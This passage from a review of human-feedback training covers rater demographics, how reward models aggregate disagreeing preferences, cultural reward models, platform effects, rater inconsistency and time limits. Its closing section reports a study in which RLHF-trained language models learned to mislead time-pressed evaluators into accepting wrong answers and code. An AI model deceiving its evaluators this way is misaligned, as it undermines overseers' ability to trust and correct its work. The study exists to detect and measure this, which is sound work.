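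A newer Google project, DIVE, extended this work to images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025) recruited raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, with about equal numbers in each. The 637 raters who remained after quality checks rated 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts on a five-point scale of harm. Raters from 20–30 of the combinations judged each image.

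The researchers estimated the probability that a random rater from one group would give a higher harm score than a random rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. For raters' own reactions, the probability was 0.57 for Black compared with White raters, 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for Generation Z (aged 18–27) compared with Generation X (44 and over). When raters judged how harmful other people would find an image, these figures fell to 0.53, 0.52 and 0.502. The groups apparently differed more in their own reactions than in how they expected others to react.

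As in DICES, combinations of traits were more informative than single traits. Black raters from Generation Z agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with other raters, while for Black raters of all ages the ratio was 1.12. HUMAINE could not have found this kind of pattern, because its statistical model adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics.

DIVE supports the general finding of DICES but is not an exact replication, because its task and material were different. Both projects used unusually contentious material. DICES used deliberate provocations, and for DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which trained raters had already disagreed. Group differences are therefore probably smaller in ordinary chatbot use.

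### Evidence that groups mostly agree

Taubenfeld and colleagues found little difference between groups in how people judged their dilemmas. They asked 550 raters which of two actions was preferable in 2,262 scenarios. Ten raters judged each scenario. One action always expressed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness, and the other went against it. In one scenario, a manager could either admit to being afraid of layoffs or hide it from the team.

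| Trait | Women / men | US / England / other | Range across four age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% / 49% | 49% / 49% / 46% | 48–51% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% / 48% | 46% / 50% / 48% | 46–51% |
| Empathy | 41% / 43% | 42% / 42% / 42% | 41–47% |
| Impulsiveness | 42% / 42% | 41% / 43% / 43% | 41–43% |

The percentages show how often each group chose the action that expressed the trait. Most differ by only a point or two between groups. The largest difference is in empathy, where raters aged 18–34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41–42% for the older groups.

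These figures are weak evidence about countries other than the US and England, because only about 7% of the ratings came from elsewhere. Groups can also disagree about individual scenarios and still have similar averages across hundreds of them. For example, if young people choose the empathetic action 70% of the time in half the scenarios and 30% in the rest, and older people do the reverse, both groups average 50% while disagreeing about every scenario.

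The results are also compatible with HUMAINE's, because a difference of two or three percentage points could change the ranking of closely matched chatbots, even though it looks negligible in this table.

Other evidence suggests that some published group differences are less reliable than they first appeared. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), 262 people rated online comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Black raters scored comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and Hispanic raters scored them 0.30 points lower. Both differences were significant, but the analysis accounted only for variation in how offensive the comments were, not in how harshly individual raters scored them.

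That omission matters because each person rated about 50 comments. If a small group happens to include two very lenient people, their 100 low ratings can make the whole group look lenient. An analysis that treats those ratings as 100 independent pieces of evidence will greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed these ratings and three other datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive comments, allowing for differences among raters and among comments. No demographic trait had a clear effect by itself in Pei and Jurgens's data or in a hate-speech dataset with 1,385 raters. Some combinations of traits still mattered. In the hate-speech data, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. These opposite patterns would partly cancel out in a simple comparison of age groups.

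Maurer and colleagues used a cautious method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so an effect that disappeared may still exist. Their more informative test used a dataset with 4,309 raters in several countries. They split the raters at random into two demographically similar groups and analysed each separately. Only about half the effects found in one group also appeared in the other. For instance, Egyptian raters responded differently to abusive words in the first group but not in the second. A demographic effect can therefore fail to appear in a second pool that closely resembles the first.

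### How much of the variation demographic traits explain

DIVE's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in ratings comes from group membership. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a probability $p$ that the first group gives the higher score implies a gap of

$$d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

standard deviations, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For two groups of equal size, membership then explains a share $d^2/(d^2+4)$ of the variance in their ratings. A five-point scale only approximates a bell curve, but the results show the order of magnitude.

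| Groups | Probability | Gap in standard deviations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.8% |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 0.503 | 0.01 | under 0.01% |

The images themselves explain much more of the variation. Agreement among DIVE's raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure is roughly the share of variation that comes from what people are rating, which suggests that the images explain about a quarter of the variation in DIVE. The comments in Pei and Jurgens's data explain a little more, with agreement at 0.29.

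About three-quarters of the variation therefore comes from something other than the image being rated. Average differences between two demographic groups account for only one or two percentage points of this. The rest includes general differences between individuals, differences in how individuals react to particular images, and carelessness. To separate these, a study would need people to rate the same images more than once. The shares also depend on the material, because if a study included many plainly harmless images, raters would agree more and the choice of image would explain more of the variation.

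Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a model to predict how individuals would rate a text. Adding raters' demographics reduced its average error by 10%, adding their answers to survey questions had about the same effect, and adding both reduced the error by 22%. The survey answers therefore contained a good deal of information that demographics did not, and most of the error remained even with both.

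This result gives demographics a larger role than the DIVE estimate does, but the two numbers measure different things. A prediction model can use combinations of traits and their interactions with the text, while the variance estimate covers only the average gap between two groups. If one group rates some texts higher than the other group does and some lower, the average gap could be zero even though group membership helps predict ratings.

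Raters' attitudes may predict their ratings better than demographics do. In the large dataset that Maurer and colleagues split in half, the only trait with a clear effect by itself in both halves was how much raters cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm. In another dataset, the best predictors were whether a rater was comfortable seeing a comment and whether they wanted it removed. Those questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that the answers explain little about why people disagree.

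### Differences that change a decision

With enough ratings, researchers can detect a difference too small to matter. DIVE's comparison of age groups was statistically significant at the 1% level, even though the probability of 0.503 is barely different from the 0.5 of a coin toss. A difference affects a decision only if it moves a result past some threshold, such as half the votes.

Suppose a group makes up a share $w$ of the pool and $w'$ of the target population. If its members choose answer A at the rate $p_1$ and everyone else chooses it at the rate $p_2$, moving from the pool to the target population changes A's win rate by

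$$(w'-w)(p_1-p_2)$$

If women choose answer A over answer B 5 percentage points more often than men do, and women make up 50% of the participant pool but 80% of the target population, A's win rate will be 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points higher in the target population. That would be enough for A to win if it had 49% of the votes in the pool, but not if it had 40%.

The lynching conversation is an example with a much larger gap. Of the 104 raters, 61 (59%) called it unsafe. If all the Black raters, who made up 22% of the pool, had been replaced by White raters with the same views as the existing White raters, the figure would have fallen by about 7.5 points to 51%, still a bare majority. In an all-White pool, only 36% would have called the conversation unsafe, so it would not have received that label.

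The rule for combining ratings also affects whether differences between groups change a developer's decision. The Black and White raters' verdicts lead to opposite decisions under majority voting within each group, but to the same decision if the developer removes a reply whenever a third of any group objects.

The best choice of chatbot depends on who will use it. HUMAINE strongly supports Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best single choice for the US and UK public among the models it tested. A company making an app for young Americans would pick Magistral instead. The rankings alone don't show how much its users would lose if it picked Gemini, because first and second place may be a fraction of a point apart.

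A rater's job sometimes matters more than any demographic trait. Trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 DICES conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues report that the expert verdict differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34%. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. These experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so the gap may reflect the rules they applied as much as their own views.

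## Whether a model trained on one pool's feedback suits other people

Developers usually train one reward model on all the raters' choices, without information about who made each one. This matters mainly where raters disagree, because the model gives each answer a single score, which then depends on the mix of people in the pool.

### What a reward model learns when raters disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, "hidden context". They proved that when there is hidden context, standard Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score that here equals the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative.

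Suppose a share $p$ of raters rank A over B over C, and the rest rank B over C over A. A beats each alternative with probability $p$. B beats A with probability $1-p$ and always beats C. The Borda counts are therefore

$$A:\; p \qquad\quad B:\; \frac{(1-p)+1}{2}=1-\frac{p}{2} \qquad\quad C:\; \frac{1-p}{2}$$

A overtakes B only when $p$ is greater than $1-p/2$, which means that $p$ must exceed two-thirds.

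| Share of raters who rank A first | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C | Majority prefers (A or B) | Training ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | B | B |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | A | B |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 | A | A |

When $p$ is between one-half and two-thirds, most raters prefer A to both other answers, but training gives B the highest score. When $p$ is 60%, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A. The reward model therefore predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although A won 60% of their comparisons. B scores highest because everyone prefers it to C, whereas 40% of raters rank A last.

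The mix of raters in the pool therefore decides whether the reward model favours A or B. A developer gets a reward model that favours A if 70% of the raters its vendor supplies are A-first, but one that favours B if 60% are. Both pools contain the same two kinds of people, and most people in both prefer A.

Reinforcement learning can magnify a small difference in scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. $\beta$ is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If $\beta$ is 10, the original model gave A and B equally often, and B's score is 0.31 higher, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A.

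The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, that the number of choices is unlimited, and that training can set each answer's score independently. Halpern and colleagues give a version that drops the equal-frequency assumption. In that version, the "random alternative" in the Borda count comes from the mix of answers the raters compared, so the result depends on the answers as well as the people. If the example included two near-identical versions of C, A would need support from three-quarters of raters to win.

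The independence assumption fails for real reward models, because a change that raises one answer's score also shifts the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose scores are linked in this way can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater. The Borda result is therefore only an approximate guide to what training tends to produce.

Many developers also replace raters' individual choices on each pair with the majority choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, so A would come first once $p$ exceeded one-half. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF also follows pairwise majorities if only one rater labels each comparison. But a single label shows only that rater's choice, and most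 of the pool might have chosen differently.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. If reading about it left 80% of raters one unit worse off and the other 20% 20 units better off, mentioning it would bring an average benefit of 3.2 units per person, yet four out of five raters would prefer an answer that left it out. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes such training as fitting the model to a "mythical" representative user, which may serve real users poorly on average.

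Developers can detect some disagreement without knowing who the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, and tested them on a dataset where raters judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% when the two were combined. The disagreement in this dataset came from two sets of instructions, and differences between groups of people may be harder to detect.

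### InstructGPT's test on new raters

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed InstructGPT's answers to raters who had supplied none of its training data and had been hired without a screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the raters who had supplied the data did. In the five-group test described earlier, reward models also lost little accuracy on new raters (69.6%, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on).

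These results show that InstructGPT's success did not depend on the tastes of a few individuals. But the screened and unscreened raters came from the same vendors and had all sought online contract work, so the unscreened raters were a new sample of the same kind of people. The prompts were also over 96% English. To test a new population, OpenAI would have needed raters such as schoolteachers in Brazil or patients using a medical chatbot.

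The comparison with GPT-3 was also an easy test, because InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions that people with quite different tastes could all have preferred it. A comparison between two good models would have been harder.

A small fall in accuracy can hide strong disagreement. Suppose the left-out raters agreed with the others on 94% of comparisons and had the opposite preference on the remaining 6%. A reward model that was right 72.4% of the time for the other raters would be right about 69.7% of the time for the left-out raters, almost exactly what OpenAI found. If the 6% were all about religion or politics, the reward model would usually be wrong about the left-out raters' preferences on those subjects.

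Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method matched the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and did not claim to have captured universal values. They called for tests on broader groups and on prompts where people disagree.

### Models trained on different groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on different groups' feedback. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. The researchers trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. They repeated this with seven base models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

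Models trained on women's feedback were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal raters' feedback scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative raters' feedback, and the difference was similar between models trained on White raters' feedback and the lower-scoring models trained on Black raters' feedback. These differences are modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between the women's and men's models.

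The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but it did not test whether each group prefers the model trained on its own feedback, which would have required women and men to judge both models. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by a single standard of emotional awareness, although the groups had disagreed about what counts as emotionally aware.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. The researchers further trained a general reward model on feedback from PRISM participants in one country, then used it to predict the choices of other participants from that country.

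| Country | General reward model | After training on the country's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| **Average** | **58.6%** | **62.1%** |

The general reward model predicted Mexican participants' preferences only slightly better than chance. Training on local data improved the predictions considerably in Mexico but made them worse in South Africa. Results for individual countries are uncertain because Oh and colleagues held out only 15% of participants for testing, an average of fewer than 20 people per country.

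The average gain of 3.6 points may also have little to do with nationality. The extra training taught the reward model what PRISM's conversations and ratings are like, which could have improved its predictions regardless of the raters' country. Testing a model trained on Chileans' feedback and one trained on Canadians' feedback on the same group of Chileans would separate the two explanations.

Oh and colleagues also tried training only on comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with the general model. Accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing, presumably because the new model learned to reverse preferences that the country shared with everyone else. Their best method gave less weight to the strongest disagreements and reached 63.4%. But a strong disagreement may be a rater's mistake or a preference distinctive to the country, and the method reduces the influence of both.

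*CRISP* (2026) reports that reward models trained on culture-specific preferences were better at picking culturally appropriate answers than much larger general ones. This suggests that a larger reward model does not make up for missing feedback, at least on questions written to involve local customs.

### Whose preferences existing reward models match

Researchers can also test existing reward models on people from different groups. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine reward models agreed with PRISM participants about which of two answers was better. For each participant trait, it reported the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

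| Trait | Range of gaps across the nine reward models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models are generally unfair to some groups, especially groups defined by location, ethnicity or religion. But a large gap alone is weak evidence of unfairness, because the highest and lowest scores among many small groups can differ widely by chance. For one reward model, a 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant. The tests may also overstate significance, since they appear to treat each comparison as independent although each participant supplied many.

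A reward model may show low agreement with a group because it learned other people's tastes, or because the group's choices are harder to predict. If one group tends to see closely matched answers, for instance, any reward model will agree with its choices less often.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) scored each possible reply to opinion survey questions with seven reward models, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with how 60 American groups had answered. The reward models tended to match the same groups best, particularly people from the South and people with less formal education. The order of groups, from best matched to worst, was very similar across reward models for income (a correlation of 0.91) and political party (0.83), but much less so for ethnicity (0.30) and hardly at all for US citizenship (0.05).

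How closely a reward model matched people overall depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is perfect. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective did not remove the bias. These results show which opinions the models score highly. They are weaker evidence about which chatbot a group would like, because a survey reply is very different from a chatbot's answer.

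### Training on a worldwide survey

Recruiting raters in dozens of countries is expensive, so *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing survey of values. The Integrated Values Survey covers 156,658 people in nationally representative samples from 92 countries. The first release of PLURAL uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries.

The team gave AI models each survey respondent's background and answers on a topic, such as the importance of family, work and leisure. The models then wrote an everyday dilemma, a reply that fitted the respondent's answers and a reply that did not. This produced about 500,000 artificial comparisons. The respondents are far more representative than most rater pools, but none of them saw these replies, so the preferences in the comparisons are only the models' predictions.

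Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, then compared each version's answers to 900 dilemmas with that country's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of cultural values. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4–6.3%, which was not statistically significant. GLOBE's scores come from middle managers, so they may not describe the general public well.

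The team also recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan. They saw pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each, and picked the answer more typical of their country's values.

| PLURAL model compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

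The percentages are estimated probabilities of choosing the PLURAL model. Neither of Brazil's results was statistically significant, nor was the overall advantage over Community Alignment. The researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the automated scores differed most, so the differences would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

The evaluators judged what was typical of their country, not what they wanted from a chatbot. A young Indian might correctly identify the more traditional answer as typical and still prefer the other one. PLURAL shows that training can move a model towards a country's average values, but it is weak evidence that people there would like the result.

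The trained models also differed much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries' GLOBE scores. A training method that imitates preferred answers instead of learning from comparisons kept 30%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the training method, so more varied feedback alone may not produce equally varied models.

### Averaging, protecting the worst-served group and personalising

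When raters disagree, a developer can train one model on everyone's feedback, prioritise the group the model serves worst, or train different models for different people.

A single averaged model is the simplest option and works well where people mostly agree, as InstructGPT's raters did. The way developers combine the ratings still matters. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, keeping every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, averaging each answer's ratings reduced it by 22.9, and taking a majority vote reduced it by only 15.8. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, so the difference between them probably comes from the information that voting discards.

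Averaging people's choices can also give a different result from averaging their scores. In the earlier example, one group chooses A over B 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time. If the first group makes up 30% of the pool, A wins 48% of comparisons overall, so a standard reward model puts B ahead. The Bradley-Terry scores for each group put A ahead by 2.20 in the first and behind by 0.85 in the second. Their weighted average puts A ahead by 0.07, because the first group's preference is stronger. To calculate this average, a developer has to know which group each rater belongs to.

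The main objection to one averaged model is that the pool's majority can outvote people who would be a majority elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win comparisons against other models without first calculating scores, avoids some problems of the Borda count. In the three-answer example, it would choose A once $p$ passed one-half. But it still uses only the participants' choices, so it does not correct for an unrepresentative pool.

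*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes protecting the worst-served group by training a reward model for each group and then looking for the language model whose lowest group score is as high as possible. In the three-answer example, suppose each group gives 2 points to its favourite answer, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. A scores 0 with the second group and C scores 0 with the first, while B scores at least 1 with both. A model that has to give a single answer will therefore give B. The relative sizes of the groups don't affect this result, as long as the pool includes enough people from each group to learn its preferences.

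This property is also the main objection to the method. If 99% of people ranked A first, the method would still choose B to suit the other 1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Developers also have to decide which groups to protect. Because demographic traits explain only a small share of disagreement, a model that suits a group overall may still serve some of its members badly.

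Protecting the worst-served group is also technically difficult, because raters' choices determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 fit the second group's choices as well as 2, 1 and 0 do, but with the higher scores the first group always looks worst served, so the method picks A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that only weighted averages of groups' scores are sure to avoid this kind of ambiguity. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served group therefore needs another way to compare how satisfied the groups are.

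Personalisation lets a model give different people different answers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a method that learns a small set of shared scoring functions from many raters, then finds how much weight each new person gives to each function. Earlier research found that as few as ten comparisons can be enough to estimate these weights. But if nobody in the original pool cared about religious observance, for example, the shared functions may not capture it, and then no choice of weights will suit someone who does.

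Some decisions, such as which posts a forum removes, have to be the same for everyone. For these, Freedman proposes a jury of personal reward models that vote on possible answers under a published voting rule. The choice of jurors and voting rule can change the result, but outsiders can inspect and challenge both. Freedman tested the system only on simulated raters, so it is unclear how well the jury would represent real people.

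Personalising by country needs less information about each user but risks stereotyping. Zhang and colleagues found large differences in preferences within all five countries they studied, so a model adjusted to the national average would suit many people poorly. Such a model could also reproduce prejudice. PLURAL includes arguments that men have more right to jobs than women, because some survey respondents believed this. Agarwal and colleagues leave developers to decide whether a model should ever express such views.

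## How the task setting changes what people answer

A participant pool that matches its target population can still give a misleading result, because the same person may answer differently under other conditions. The platform, the wording of the request, the time available and the rater's state can all affect their answers. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### What people reward on different platforms

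Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven public preference datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?* without deciding in advance what to look for.

1. An AI model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes each difference using about four of 32 possible features.
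2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match it better than chance would.
3. A regression estimates how much more often an answer wins when it has the feature, holding length constant.

On average, the features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues left out non-English prompts and questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics problems.

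| Dataset | Who made the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors voting on replies to their own prompts | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Raters for an early Anthropic assistant | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Prolific members discussing values and controversies | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
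| Reddit | Users upvoting comments | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

To compare the datasets directly, the team had an AI judge look for the same features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Direct answers and structured formatting did well across the datasets.

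These differences don't show that Reddit users and HH-RLHF raters have different tastes, because the prompts, the answers and the way of choosing also differed. Reddit's answers are comments written by people, and nobody compared them side by side. Instead, one comment counts as preferred over another if it has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Someone can upvote a joke because it is funny and still want a serious answer from a chatbot.

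The task setting also complicates the results on refusals. An Arena voter wrote the request, so a refusal denies them something they wanted. An HH-RLHF rater was working for a company that wanted a harmless assistant. The same person might therefore vote against a refusal on Arena but prefer it as an HH-RLHF rater.

Prompts can also make a preference easy to misread. Raters may have given sustainability its 34-point penalty in Community Alignment because it was off topic, rather than because they didn't care about the environment. Movva and colleagues found that it was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn the penalty and apply it to questions where the environment matters.

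PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but offered them different ranges of answers, so even these two datasets are hard to compare. The setting can't explain every difference, though, because people also differ within a single dataset. An estimated 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although raters overall chose lists by a wide margin.

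The choice of platform can greatly affect a trained model. A reward model trained on Arena votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons that most clearly contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer. The score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests.

Reversing such votes also moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on Arena's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 66%. The new ranking no longer reflects what the voters preferred, though a developer may have good reason to overrule those who reward unsafe answers.

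### Answers without a settled preference

Comparing platforms can't show whether an individual would change their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this more directly with people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. They distinguish settled preferences from two weaker kinds of answer.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies because the task requires it. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. It contains some information, but rewording the question can change it, as when people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

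Researchers can check whether the task setting is affecting a person's answers by asking a question again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the answer options, or comparing the person's answers to related questions. These checks can't detect people who understand the question differently from others. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "kind" will look consistent, even if everyone else takes it to mean "informative".

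Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM participants who had rated answers to near-identical prompts. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), a person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same answer. In the other 71, the person may simply have preferred one answer.

A stricter test used only the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

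The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misreadings or similar errors, and one as a real but unsettled view. These labels depend heavily on the researchers' own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. In some cases, raters may have been comparing answers rather than scoring at random, because PRISM's participants often rated several answers side by side. A plain greeting might score 100 beside poor answers and 50 beside better ones.

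The team tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful requests to an AI were. It includes three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm rating for each wording | Raters who changed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
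| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Many raters changed their scores for the app requests, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so a larger pool would give a reliable average. For the reactor requests, the average moved by 15 points, and more raters would only measure that shift more precisely. One version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, which may have sounded more legitimate. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and there were only three pairs, so the results show that wording can matter but not how often it does.

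Random choices can make two pools look different when their preferences are the same. Suppose that in both pools, 80% of people with a preference choose response A. If 10% of one pool's choices are coin flips, A wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% of its comparisons. If 40% of the other pool's choices are coin flips, A wins 68%. A researcher could easily mistake this 9-point gap for a difference in values.

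### Who remains after filtering

One remedy is to remove inconsistent raters, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues flipped the 18.6% of harm verdicts mentioned earlier. Their filter did not use repeated questions, however. It measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm or privacy:

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of their ratings chosen at random}}$$

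A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as in general. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it could also result from careful reading.

Suppose that, for each of two raters, randomly chosen ratings have an average variance of 1,200. The first rater scores five requests about child safety 90, 90, 95, 100 and 100, for a ratio of 0.02. The second scores them 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, because some seem to come from worried parents and others from abusers. Their ratio is 1.04. The filter would keep the first rater, who reacted to the topic, and remove the second for distinguishing between the requests.

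This may help explain why the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Someone who rates nearly everything in a theme as very harmful has little room to vary. The 13-point figure is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents it as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the average by about 6.6 points.

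The changed verdicts are also hard to interpret without a comparison. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when all the raters came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they all came from the less consistent half. Using a random half would probably have changed some close verdicts too, so only changes beyond the number a random half produces would be evidence that consistency matters.

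Filtering out inconsistent raters would probably not change the pool's demographic make-up much. Among 97 raters, traits such as age, sex, ethnicity, education, income and political views explained little of the variation in inconsistency, although the sample was too small to rule out small differences.

Filtering out inconsistent raters would change which opinions remain, because the less consistent raters were more permissive. A pool could match the census before and after filtering and still become stricter about harm. If the permissive raters had no settled views, removing them improves the data, but if they were judging each request on its details, the filter removes a real point of view, and weighting the remaining raters by age or ethnicity would not restore it.

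Repeating items would distinguish these two possibilities better, since a careful reader should score the same request similarly both times. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. It is still unclear whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

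### Time limits

Raters in a hurry have to rely on what they can check quickly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. An AI had chosen one answer and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of one in that time. Ten students had ten minutes each to decide whether an AI-written program was correct.

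Evaluators judged work from small language models before and after RLHF. The training barely improved accuracy, but evaluators accepted many more of the models' mistakes after it.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
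| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Every evaluator had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much the limit affected the results. It probably mattered, because the reading evaluators used their full three minutes and the programming evaluators averaged about nine of their ten. With an hour, a reader could check an invented quotation against the passage, and a programmer could run more tests. Extra time might reduce the gap between the two versions of a model as well as the total number of mistakes, which would make time an effect modifier. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign similar evaluators to short or long limits.

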